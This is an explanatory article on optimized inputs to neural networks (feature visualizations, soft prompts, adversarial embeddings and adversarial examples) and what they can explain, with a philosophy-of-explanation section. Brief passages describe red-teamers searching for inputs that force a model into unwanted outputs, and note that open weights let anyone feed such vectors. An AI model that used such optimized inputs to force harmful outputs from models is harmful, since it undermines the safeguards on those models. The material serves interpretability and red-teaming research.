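# Optimized inputs outside natural data as explanations of neural networks

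## Real inputs, optimized inputs and how a network receives them

An optimized input to a neural network is one found by a search that maximizes some quantity measured in the network, rather than taken from data. The quantity might be the response of a single unit in an image classifier, or the probability that a language model writes a chosen sentence. Interpretability researchers use optimized inputs to study what the parts of a trained network compute, since an input that strongly activates one part seems to be a clue to its function. Red-teamers use them to make a model misbehave before anyone else does, since a search can find harmful inputs that no tester would think to type.

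Optimization often produces an input outside natural data, meaning the images or sentences that a model trains on or receives in use. Examples include a square of coloured static that a classifier labels "bell pepper" and a list of numbers that matches no word. Whether such an input still explains anything about the model depends partly on how images and words are fed into a network.

### Pixels, tokens and embeddings

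An image classifier receives a grid of numbers. A colour picture has three values per pixel (red, green, blue), so CaffeNet, an older classifier that many early studies used, takes in 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 numbers. The first layer multiplies these by its weights and adds up the results, which works for any numbers. Photographs make up an extremely small share of the possible grids, and a grid filled at random almost always looks like static.

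A tokenizer converts text into numbers before a network receives it. It first cuts a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The vocabulary was built by starting from single bytes and merging sequences that often occur together. According to Hugging Face's documentation page *GPT-2*, the tokenizer turns "Hello world" into the numbers 15496 and 995. If a space precedes "Hello", the first number becomes 18435, because the space counts as part of the token.

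Each of those numbers selects one row of a large table. That row is the token embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that the model learned in training. The rows have 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. According to Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean — Sort Of*, each row has 4,096 numbers in Meta's Llama 3 and 12,288 in GPT-3.

After the lookup, the network computes only with vectors, so a programmer can skip the lookup and supply the vectors directly. Hugging Face's version of GPT-2 has an option, `inputs_embeds`, that takes vectors in place of token numbers, and the model will run on any vectors of the right length.

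A synthesized image can be rounded to ordinary pixel values and saved as a file that anyone can upload. With text, an invented vector doesn't correspond to anything a user could type, so feeding it to a model requires access to the software behind the text box.

### Gradient ascent on an input

As an input passes through a network, each layer produces numbers called activations. A unit (or neuron) is one position in a layer, and its activation is the number produced there for a given input. The gradient of an activation gives, for each adjustable number, how fast the activation rises as that number rises.

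In training, the adjustable numbers are the weights, and the procedure moves them so as to reduce the model's error. Input optimization holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input instead. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give the basic rule for an input x and the activation a(x) of a chosen unit:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ

The search starts from a random input x₀. Each step runs the current input through the network, computes the slope of the activation a with respect to every input number, and adds a small multiple ε of those slopes to the input. The steps repeat until a passes a threshold or the search reaches its maximum number of steps. The update rule does not refer to photographs or sentences, so it does not keep the search near them.

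Embedding vectors can be adjusted gradually, but token numbers can't, because there is nothing halfway between token 995 and token 996. This is the main reason language model researchers so often optimize vectors first and look for matching words afterwards.

### A static-filled pepper, a maths prompt and a novel in one vector

A feature visualization is an image synthesized to activate a chosen unit of a vision network strongly. Nguyen and colleagues show one for CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output. Gradient ascent from a random image produced a picture that strongly activates the unit and that the network classifies as a bell pepper. To a human eye it is fine-grained noise. (Most published visualizations look far better, because their makers add an image prior, a penalty or constraint that pushes the picture towards natural ones.)

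A soft prompt is a short sequence of trained vectors that stands in for token embeddings. Textbooks such as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) call an ordinary prompt, made of tokens, a hard prompt. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) describes a soft prompt for mathematics made of 256 vectors of 2,880 numbers each, placed at the start of the system message of a 20-billion-parameter model. It was meant to make the model imitate a second version that had gone through reinforcement learning. On a set of maths questions, the plain model scored 77.5 percent and the second version 90.6 percent. At its best point in training, the soft prompt closed 93 percent of that gap without changing any of the plain model's weights.

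An adversarial embedding has the same form but is optimized for a narrower purpose, to force one particular output. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) give a harmless example in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They took passages from old novels and optimized one vector for each until a frozen model reproduced the passage from that vector. With Llama 3.1 8B, this worked for passages of up to 1,568 tokens, or several pages of a book.

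That figure needed a correction. Kuratov and colleagues counted a passage as reproduced at 99 percent accuracy, measured by supplying the correct preceding tokens at each step. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) let the model generate the passage on its own from the vector and found an average accuracy of only 40 percent at that length. The errors tended to start at the first or second token, and the rest of the passage then went wrong. When they lengthened the passage one token at a time and required a perfect copy at every stage, they still reached 1,438 tokens on average, nearly as many as first reported.

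### How much room a few vectors have

GPT-2 small has 50,257⁵ possible five-token prompts, about 3.2 × 10²³, which form a finite set of isolated points. Five free vectors consist of 5 × 768 = 3,840 real numbers and can lie anywhere, including between those points. Five tokens carry at most about 78 bits, while five vectors stored at 16 bits per number carry 61,440.

Kuratov and colleagues use the same arithmetic to calculate an upper limit on how many tokens a vector could hold. They multiply the vector's number of dimensions by the bits per dimension, then divide by the bits per token. For GPT-2 small, the limit is about 787 tokens.

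The bound concerns storage, and a larger search space may not make every behaviour available in a frozen model. In *Distribution Prompting* (2025), soft prompts generally matched a target set of next-word probabilities more closely than real tokens did. But a soft prompt of five vectors got Llama 3.2 1B to match the target almost exactly only when the probability was concentrated on a few words. The match was worse for more evenly spread targets, whichever of five starting points the search used.

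### Three conditions that people run together

People call all sorts of optimized text inputs "unnatural" or "gibberish". At least three different things go by those names.

In *Mapping the semantic void*, the blogger mwatkins (2023) placed random vectors that match no token into the embedding space of GPT-J, an older open model, and prompted it for "a typical definition" of each. The model produced grammatical definitions at every distance tried. For the vector at the exact average of all token embeddings, the definition was "a person who is not a member of a group". Definitions for vectors farther out included small round holes and pieces of yellowish metal. When mwatkins later gave the same prompt with nothing between the quotation marks, the output was "A person who is a member of a group." At least some of the definitions therefore look like what the model produces when it is given nothing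 to define, rather than hidden meanings in the embedding space.

An optimized input can consist of real tokens that form no sentence. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) took ordinary prompts, collected 100 responses to each, and searched for a different token string that would make those responses as probable as possible. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search returned a string with "aerate soil" in the middle and scraps of several languages around it. They measured how far each prompt's distribution of responses was from the original's using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The garbled string scored 3.7, while a readable paraphrase by GPT-4 scored 19.4. Every token in such a string is in the vocabulary, so anyone can paste it into a chat window. Many of the strings also worked on other models of the time. With Gemini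 Pro, 75 of 100 got responses with the top rating for answering the original prompt.

*Fluent sentences nobody would write.* "The lighthouse filed its tax return in lukewarm gravel" is grammatical and uses common words, but it probably never appeared anywhere before this page. A search over real tokens can be pushed towards sentences like this with a fluency penalty, which marks down strings that have low probability under a language model. The penalty makes the text grammatical but doesn't ensure that anybody would have a reason to say it.

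A result for one of these conditions doesn't establish the same result for the others. If free vectors produce an effect, there may be no string that produces it too. Even if a string of fragments does, users may never happen to write a sentence like it.

### Directions inside the network

Researchers also read and alter activations in the middle of a network, and two tools for this come up often in work on optimized inputs.

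A sparse autoencoder is a small second network, trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few entries in a long list of learned directions. Each direction is a sparse autoencoder feature and often matches a recognizable concept. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) computes feature strengths z = ReLU(Wx + b) from an activation vector x, where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and rebuilds the vector as x̂ = Dz. Training penalizes both the rebuilding error and the total feature strength, so most features stay at zero for any one token. Its autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B has 65,536 features for activations of 4,096 numbers.

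A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. mwatkins describes the same operation on embeddings. Subtracting enough of a direction that tracks whether a word begins with "I" from the embedding of "icon" makes GPT-J answer that the word begins with some other letter. Moving an embedding too far along such a direction also makes the model lose the word's meaning.

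### Measuring distance from natural data

Inputs far from natural data are usually called off-manifold. The term comes from the idea that real sentences or photographs occupy a thin, curved sheet (a manifold) in a much larger space. This idea fits token embeddings only loosely. They are separate points, and *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) lists many tokens at which a statistical test rejects the idea that the embeddings lie on a smooth sheet. In practice, people use one of several proxies to judge whether an input is off-manifold, and each misses some cases.

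The simplest is distance to the nearest token embedding. It comes either as a straight-line distance or as cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, found that soft prompts occupy regions of embedding space separate from those of natural language. A raw distance means little without a baseline, however. Among 10 million random pairs of GPT-J's own tokens, mwatkins found an average distance of 1.42 and a maximum of 1.75, so real words are already far from one another. (Commenters on the post pointed out that random points in thousands of dimensions behave much the same way.)

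A small distance from real tokens can be misleading. A garbled string of real tokens has distance zero at every position because the measure ignores order. Tokens that rarely or never appear in the model's training data also have distance zero. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) explains that the vocabulary can contain such tokens because developers build the tokenizer separately, often on different data. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, the vectors trained for the 20-billion-parameter model barely changed direction from the tokens they started as, with a cosine of 0.999, but the trained maths prompt closed 87 percent of the gap between the two models' next-token predictions, compared with 2 percent for its starting point.

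In many current models that accept photographs, a vector can also be far from every word and still be ordinary input. These models convert patches of the image into vectors and feed them to a language model alongside the text. Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, compared such vectors with the vocabulary and found that for most patches the cosine similarity to the closest word was about 0.1. The closest words were junk such as "_status", but by the output layer the same positions often corresponded to fitting words, such as "tail" and "belly" for a picture of a cat. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) adds that image vectors are already organized by meaning when they enter the language model, while token embeddings largely are not.

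Perplexity measures something else: how surprising a text is to a language model. For N tokens it is

exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

so a perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. It catches the garbled strings that nearest-token distance lets through. It can't score a free vector at all, because the model assigns probabilities only to vocabulary items. It tends to pass fluent nonsense, and it penalizes real text of an unfamiliar kind. Radford and colleagues report that GPT-2 small had a perplexity of 29 on one collection of Wikipedia articles and 75 on a benchmark of human-written sentences in shuffled order.

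The third stand-in looks at activations, so it works for words and free vectors alike. If a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary activations rebuilds a new one badly, or needs unusually many features to do it, the input has probably put the model in an unusual state. Suresh and colleagues combine both signs in one score:

‖x − x̂‖²/s + Σ zᵢ · log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here s is the typical rebuilding error on training data and pᵢ is how often feature i is active there, so rare features add more to the score. In a test on a small model trained only on children's stories without typos, the model's activations involved nearly 30 percent more features when every word had a typo. With typos in half the words, the average score rose from 528 to 569. With typos in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped heavily with those of clean text, so the score can miss mild departures from the training data.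 For image classifiers, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a related test, which flags a picture when its features differ too much from the average for the class the network predicts.

A score of this kind depends on the text used to train the autoencoder. The one for Llama was trained on chat logs, so ordinary text of another kind could score as unnatural. An optimizer could also keep the score low while optimizing for its real target. The measures also differ from one another, so an input that is close to natural data by one measure may be well outside it by another. On the stories with typos in a fifth of the words, Suresh and colleagues found almost no correlation (below 0.09) between their score and two established ones, the entropy of the model's predictions and a statistical distance between activations.

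## Deciding what an optimized input is supposed to explain

An input that lies far from natural data by every measure can still be good evidence for some claims about a model, though it is very weak evidence for others. Papers that use optimized inputs sometimes shift from one claim to another, so it helps to separate the claims before weighing the evidence.

### Four claims about one soft prompt

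In an invented case, a language model gives wrong answers whenever testers ask it for the Faroese names of birds. A researcher collects 200 birds with their Faroese names and optimizes a soft prompt of eight vectors, each of 4,096 numbers, until the model names all 200 correctly. The researcher also notices that one sparse autoencoder feature activates more strongly on the soft prompt than on any text in a large sample, and labels that feature "Faroese".

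At minimum, the researcher can claim that some input, real or not, makes this model name these birds in Faroese. This is an existence claim. To establish it, the researcher runs the unmodified model on the vectors and lets other people repeat the run. The claim fails if the result depends on something besides the vectors, such as altered weights or a scoring method that feeds the model part of the answer. Existence claims are most useful for refuting sweeping statements. If the developer had announced that no input could make the model produce Faroese bird names, a single soft prompt that did so would prove the developer wrong. A failed search would support the developer only weakly, because a better search might succeed.

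Labeling the feature "Faroese" is a normal-processing claim that it responds to Faroese in ordinary text. The soft prompt can suggest this, but the evidence has to come from ordinary text. The feature should be active on Faroese news articles and inactive on Icelandic ones, and switching it off should make the model worse at processing real Faroese. If the feature stays at zero on real Faroese, the claim is false, however strongly the soft prompt activates the feature. The claim is also doubtful if the soft prompt activates the feature through different earlier units than real text does. Researchers have made this comparison for synthetic images in vision networks.

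The stored-knowledge claim is that the weights already contained the names and the soft prompt only brought them out. The rival explanation is that the optimizer wrote the names into the vectors, which have ample capacity for them. Eight such vectors at 16 bits per number hold 524,288 bits, while 200 names of five tokens each, from a vocabulary of 128,000, take about 17,000. So success on the 200 training birds is almost no evidence about the weights. Correct names for birds that the researcher kept out of the search would be much better evidence, since those names were not used in the optimization. If the model gets the training birds right and the other birds wrong, the vectors probably supplied the answers.

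A reachability claim is about what people can make a model do by typing. One string of real tokens that produces the Faroese names establishes it. Refuting it is much harder, because nobody can try every string, and each failed search only makes the claim less likely. How much the claim matters depends on how the developer releases the model. A company can perhaps ignore vectors that no customer can send if it offers only a text box, but not if it publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can supply vectors too.

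If a behaviour is reachable, it exists, but few other inferences between the claims hold. A model could have the Faroese bird names stored in its weights even if no input string makes it output them. And a user who pastes a bird dictionary into the prompt could get perfect Faroese names from a model that has none stored in its weights.

### Causes and things that accompany them

The best-known argument for reading optimized inputs as evidence about normal processing comes from *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah and Schubert. The usual alternative is to search a dataset for the pictures that activate a unit most. If those pictures all show dogs' heads, they also contain eyes, noses, fur and probably some grass. Because these things appear together in photographs, we can't tell from the pictures alone which of them the unit responds to. Gradient ascent, by contrast, adds only what raises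 the activation. If grass doesn't affect the activation, the gradient in that direction is zero and no grass appears in the result.

The first image optimized for one unit in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, had eyes and downward-curving edges, much like the top of a dog's head. Olah and Schubert then optimized several images together, with an added term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, but all of them had the texture of fur. The photographs that activated the unit were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur.

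The spoon supports using optimization, because someone who saw only the dog photographs might well have called the unit a dog detector. But the first optimized image could have led to the same mistake. A single run of gradient ascent finds one way to activate a unit, and the resulting image can include details the unit doesn't need, such as the eyes here. Identifying what the unit responds to took several optimized images and a check against real photographs.

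A more serious difficulty is that what makes the unit fire in an image produced by gradient ascent may never make it fire in a photograph. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges this problem. Without constraints, the search fills the image with fine-grained patterns, which the article describes as a kind of cheating and links to adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them). An image prior suppresses these patterns, but a weak prior leaves the image less connected to real use, while a strong one makes it realistic but can bring back the correlations that optimization was supposed to remove. When the prior is itself a network trained on photographs, it may also be unclear which parts of the picture came from which network.

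Even when a visualization contains the cause of a unit's activation, people may not be able to identify it. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* describes a test in which participants saw two copies of a picture, each with a different square covered, and judged which covered square changed a unit's activation more. They were right 68 percent of the time with visualizations and 60 percent without them. The researchers concluded that visualizations convey less causal understanding than people had thought.

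### Learning from mislabelled pictures

It is tempting to throw away the fine-grained patterns as noise. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave a strong reason to hesitate. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it goes along with the label on average:

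E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it stays useful after an adversary has made the worst permitted small change δ to each input:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps to classify ordinary photographs, but a change too small for people to notice can make it indicate the wrong class. Standard training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, whether or not people can see it.

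To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to a person. They picked a new class for each training picture, searched for a barely visible change that made an ordinary classifier assign the picture to that class, and relabelled the picture to match. A photograph that still plainly showed a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

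In one version they chose each new class at random, and in another they used a fixed rule that assigned every dog, for example, to the class "frog". They did this for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and for a reduced version of the larger set ImageNet.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary reduced-ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
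| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10 percent on CIFAR-10. The test photographs are unaltered, so whatever the new classifier learned from the altered pictures must also occur in ordinary ones. The last row has the lowest scores but may be the most striking, because under the fixed rule, a classifier that relied on what people see would label every real dog a frog and score close to zero.

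Ilyas and colleagues report that, in the random version, a little of the accuracy comes from visible features that leak into the alterations. They also report that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new classifier learns nothing useful, so not every adversarial example works through features of the data.

The result challenges the defence of image priors. Ilyas and colleagues argue that a prior which makes explanations look sensible also hides features the network uses. If they are right, a clean visualization of a "dog" unit could be less faithful to the network than an ugly one. But their experiment doesn't show that any given patch of static affects the network's response to photographs. Each altered picture stayed within a small distance of a real one, while the search that produced the bell-pepper static in CaffeNet had no such limit.

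Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, synthesized images closer to that static. The images look like noise to people, but an ordinary classifier's last internal layer represents them much as it represents real photographs. A new classifier trained on these images and their labels reached about 65 percent of the accuracy that real photographs gave. When Li and colleagues trained a diffusion model (a network that learns to restore noisy images) on them and tested what it had learned, the figure was about 14 percent. Synthetic images with visible shapes and colours gave 88 percent for the classifier and 86 percent for the diffusion model. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one kind of training.

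That seems right about pictures, but it matters less for explaining a particular classifier. If the classifier relies on a shortcut to sort ordinary photographs, a correct explanation of the classifier has to include the shortcut.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) offer a way to sort individual cases. They train four more copies of the attacked classifier from different random starting weights and average the copies' predictions. Then they measure how far the averaged prediction moves between the original picture and the altered one, and divide by the typical distance between ordinary pictures of the two classes. A score near 1 means the alteration changed something all the copies had learned from the data, while a score near 0 suggests a quirk of one set of weights, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

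The bugs were fragile. Crawford and colleagues slightly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the altered pictures, as they had done with pictures in training. Alterations from a standard attack still produced the wrong class 95 percent of the time. Alterations designed not to transfer to the other copies still produced it only 4 percent of the time, and the classifier returned to the right answer 86 percent of the time. Very weak attacks tended to exploit bugs and stronger ones features of the data, although Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between the two.

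The same test is harder to run on the Faroese soft prompt. Two language models trained from different starting weights have different embedding tables, so vectors made for one are usually meaningless in the other. A researcher would have to repeat the whole search on the second model, and success would show that both models can do the task with some soft prompt, but not that the first soft prompt relied on anything the models share.

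### Artefacts

A pattern can be predictive without being what anyone wants to study. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that the debate over adversarial examples has relied too much on a choice between signal and noise, and adds a third category, the artefact. A lens flare in a photograph gives reliable information about where the light was, but its shape depends on the lens as much as on the scene. Buckner's own example comes from cycling through a forest in Germany, where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a visual migraine. The jagged shimmer in his vision perfectly predicted that he was cycling there on a sunny day, but it was not a feature of the forest.

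A third example comes from mathematics. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps suddenly, the sum overshoots, and adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump without removing it. The overshoot accurately shows where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal's height.

Buckner doesn't conclude that non-robust features are artefacts. Some birds see colours that people can't, and plumage that looks drab to us may have markings that matter a great deal to a mate. Failing to see a pattern is therefore no proof that the pattern isn't there. He proposes three ways to investigate:

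- Find out what produces the pattern, such as a particular design choice in the network.
- Look for the same pattern with quite different methods, since an artefact of one method is less likely to turn up in the others.
- Intervene on the pattern and see what changes. Migraine medication would have removed the shimmer and left the forest as it was.

The first of these has already had some success with feature visualization. According to Olah and Schubert, part of the fine-grained noise comes from layers that skip across the image in steps or pool neighbouring values, which creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. This noise reflects how the network passes gradients back to its input, and it needn't correspond to anything a unit detects in photographs.

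Buckner is mostly concerned with scientists who use networks to study something else, such as how proteins fold. Interpretability researchers study the network itself, which changes what they should discard. Someone testing a lens can learn from a flare that would spoil a photograph of a street. Similarly, an artefact can be good evidence for an existence claim, because it is a real fact about how the network responds. It becomes misleading when someone presents it as what a unit detects in photographs.

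### The smallest change that flips a decision

Optimized inputs do have an accepted use as explanations, in decisions about loans and university places. A counterfactual explanation describes the closest alternative input that would have changed the outcome. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives the example of a rejected applicant who learns that a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan would have secured the credit. An adversarial example for the same system might be a form on which the applicant claims two more pets than she has. Both come out of the same search:

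minimize over x′:  d(x, x′) + λ · d′( f(x′), y\* )

Here x is the original application, x′ is the altered one, f is the model and y\* is the desired decision. The first term keeps the change small, the second pushes the decision towards y\*, and λ sets the balance between them.

Some researchers regard counterfactuals and adversarial examples as the same object because the mathematics is the same. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) calls them formally equivalent but argues that they differ in meaning, since a person can understand a change in salary but usually not a change in 3,000 pixel values. Freiesleben disagrees, using the example of a classifier that is never wrong. It would still have counterfactuals, such as a sensible picture showing what would turn a 3 into a 9, but it would have no adversarial examples, because those must be misclassified. He adds a smaller difference,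 that only a counterfactual has to be as close as possible to the original. If a counterfactual loan application also changed the applicant's gender for no reason, she might think she had been refused because of her gender.

The Faroese soft prompt fits neither definition well. An input can be misclassified only if it has a correct label, and Freiesleben points out that unrealistic inputs may have none. No expert could say what the right response to eight invented vectors is. (The term "adversarial embedding" is looser than his definition, since the forced output needn't be a mistake.) The soft prompt isn't a counterfactual either, unless it is the closest successful alternative to some original input.

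A researcher could repair this by starting from a real prompt that fails and looking for the smallest change to its embeddings that makes it succeed. The result would answer a definite question about that prompt, but it might still be hard to interpret. Freiesleben explains that the training data cover only a tiny part of the space of possible images, so a search for the nearest image with a different label will probably find one unlike those the classifier trained on. The classifier's answers on such images are unreliable, even though the images often look realistic. Slightly altering an embedding also gives the model an input it did not train on, because the embedding no longer matches any token.

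### Frictionless planes

Many people would say that an explanation of a model has to be true of what the model does. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes a similar requirement when it defines the field as the study of causal, falsifiable and "ontic" explanations, where "ontic" means roughly that they concern what is really there. On this view, an input that never occurs seems a poor starting point for an explanation.

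The obvious reply is that physics explains real motion using frictionless planes. Fleisher (2022) makes a similar reply in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* to defend methods that approximate a complicated network with a simple equation. Critics say these methods give only "ersatz understanding", because the equation works differently from the network and sometimes gives different outputs. Fleisher answers that successful science uses many deliberate falsehoods, called idealizations. For example, the ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they never interacted, and biologists use a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing bat population to explain why vampire bats share food.

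Fleisher lists three signs that a falsehood is an idealization and not just a mistake. The falsehood makes the model simple enough to understand, marks what doesn't matter by giving it an obviously false value, and directs attention to one causal pattern among many. None of these signs is conclusive, because anyone can write down a simple and false model. Fleisher therefore also requires the ordinary signs of success, such as accurate predictions.

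Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, argues for a stricter test, adopted from the philosopher Michael Strevens, under which an idealization may distort only what makes no difference to the result. A Dutch health institute's model of nitrogen pollution failed this test. The institute assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much farther. This saved computing time but changed the result, putting too much of the blame on farmers. The ideal gas law passes at low pressure and high temperature, where physicists can put the interactions between molecules back in and confirm that they hardly change the answer.

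A sliding block passes the same check. On a slope of angle θ with friction coefficient μ, it accelerates at

a = g (sin θ − μ cos θ)

At 30 degrees without friction, this gives 4.90 metres per second squared. With μ = 0.01 it gives 4.82, and with μ = 0.05 it gives 4.48. The real case approaches the ideal one as friction decreases, and the difference between them shows how large the error is at each value of μ.

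Unlike a frictionless plane, the eight optimized vectors exist, and the model really does process them. The idealization comes in only when somebody says "this is what the feature responds to" and means ordinary text. The comparison with physics can therefore support a normal-processing claim, but an existence claim doesn't need it. It doesn't help a reachability claim, because a user either can or can't send an input that works.

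Fleisher's account is more permissive than Sullivan's test, since it accepts the bat model, which also leaves out things that affect real bats. But both accounts require the causal pattern that a model displays to operate in the real system. Real bats gain from returning favours, for example, and real gases press harder on their containers when heated. An optimized input meets this condition if whatever makes the unit respond to it also makes the unit respond to natural data, and if the input's unnatural parts make no difference to the response.

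A researcher could check this by adapting a rule Sullivan describes, which is to remove what the explanation treats as irrelevant and see whether the network's decision stays the same. The GoogLeNet fur unit does fairly well on this test. Its optimized images show fur without a dog, but the missing dog seems not to matter, since real fur and even a furry-looking spoon activate the unit. For the CaffeNet pepper, a researcher could blur out the static. If the unit then stops responding, the static was activating it, and an explanation in terms of peppers misrepresents what made the difference. For the Faroese feature, a researcher would need a series of inputs that lead from the soft prompt towards real Faroese sentences, with the feature staying active throughout for the same reasons.

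Physicists also know roughly where the gas law stops working and can use another equation at high pressure. For most optimized inputs, nobody has worked out where the comparable limit lies, and the search tends toward extremes because it maximizes activation.

Sullivan adds that an idealization can mislead people who don't know which part of it is false. The ideal gas model doesn't mislead physicists, because they know that molecules interact. Similarly, nobody mistakes a square of coloured static for a photograph. But a visualization made with a strong image prior can look like a picture of a real object, and a viewer can't tell which parts the unit responded to and which parts came from the prior.

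## Synthesizing an image that activates a chosen unit

A viewer has to know how an image was made to judge how much of it comes from the unit and how much from the image prior. Most methods use the same basic search and differ in what they add to it.

### The basic search

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the search under the name activation maximization. They worked with small networks trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural photographs. For a unit with activation a(x), they looked for the image

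x\* = argmax a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here argmax means "the x that makes this largest", ‖x‖ is the length of the image treated as one long vector of pixels, and ρ is the average length of the training examples. A limit like this is necessary because a first-layer unit computes little more than a weighted sum w · x. Doubling every pixel doubles a positive sum, so without a limit there is no largest value. With the length fixed, the best image is x = ρw/‖w‖, a scaled copy of the unit's weights. Deeper units have no such formula, so Erhan and colleagues used gradient ascent. They started from random pixel values between 0 and 1, rescaled the image to length ρ after every step, and stopped when the activation had almost stopped rising.

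They ran this from nine random starts per unit and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern. The patterns also tended to activate the unit they were made for much more than neighbouring units, and they looked interpretable even in the third layer.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the search to a classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They replaced the fixed length with a penalty:

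x\* = argmax [ S(x) − λ‖x‖² ]

S(x) is the classifier's raw score for one class. The general form is a(x) − λR(x), where the penalty R can be any measure of how unlike a photograph the image is. Setting λ to zero leaves the unconstrained objective, argmax a(x).

The choice of quantity to maximize also matters. A classifier computes the probability of a class by dividing exp(S), where S is the raw score for that class, by the sum of exp(S) over all classes. A search for a high probability can therefore succeed by lowering the other scores, without adding anything that belongs to the chosen class, so Simonyan and colleagues maximized the raw score instead. But according to the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues, an image optimized for a high raw "hartebeest" score is likely to activate "impala" strongly as well, since the two antelopes look alike, so it may not show what is distinctive about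 either unit. They recommend maximizing the logarithm of the probability, which worked well in practice.

### Why the result is static

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) repeated the search on AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, until the network gave the chosen class a probability of 99.99 percent. Most of the resulting images were unrecognizable. Adding a penalty made them easier to recognize but slightly lowered the network's confidence.

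The same researchers also produced such images without a gradient, so the gradient isn't the sole cause. They randomly changed a population of pictures and kept whichever scored highest for each class. When they changed pixels independently, the median confidence after 20,000 generations was 22 percent, though 45 classes had an image above 99 percent. When they evolved small formulas that draw symmetrical and repeating patterns, the median reached 88 percent after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs. People wouldn't have guessed the classes from these images, but once they knew the label they could often find a reason for it, such as red stitching on white for "baseball".

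Their explanation is that a classifier learns to estimate p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an image x, but never has to estimate p(x), the probability of the image itself. Training only requires boundaries that separate peppers from candles and dogs. The region on the pepper side can be far larger than the part that contains photographs of peppers, and nothing in training discourages high confidence in the rest of it.

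This explains the confidence but not the fine grain, which comes partly from the number of pixels. Suppose an image has 154,587 adjustable numbers, as in CaffeNet, and the activation is equally sensitive to each. If every number moves by the same tiny amount in the direction that raises the activation, the small gains add up. If the directions are random, most gains and losses cancel, and the typical change is about 390 times smaller (the square root of 154,587). So a faint pattern can change the activation greatly when it exactly follows the slopes, meaning the rates at which the activation changes with each number. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, add that these slopes often vary sharply from one pixel to the next, whereas photographs mostly change gradually.

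The problem seems to be worse in newer networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin et al., 2023) optimized images for every class of a vision transformer, a more recent type of classifier. The images had far more fine detail than photographs do, even when made with an earlier method designed to suppress it. Fel and colleagues did not find this excess in the older networks LeNet and VGG.

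### Smoothing and shaking the image

An image prior supplies the missing p(x). The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues makes this explicit by writing each step of the search as a climb on two slopes at once:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ · ∂log p(y|xₜ)/∂xₜ + ε₂ · ∂log p(xₜ)/∂xₜ + noise

Leaving out the second slope amounts to assuming that every possible grid of pixels is equally likely. Simonyan and colleagues' penalty instead treats pixel values near their average as more likely. It discourages extreme colours but doesn't require neighbouring pixels to resemble each other, so the image can still contain plenty of static.

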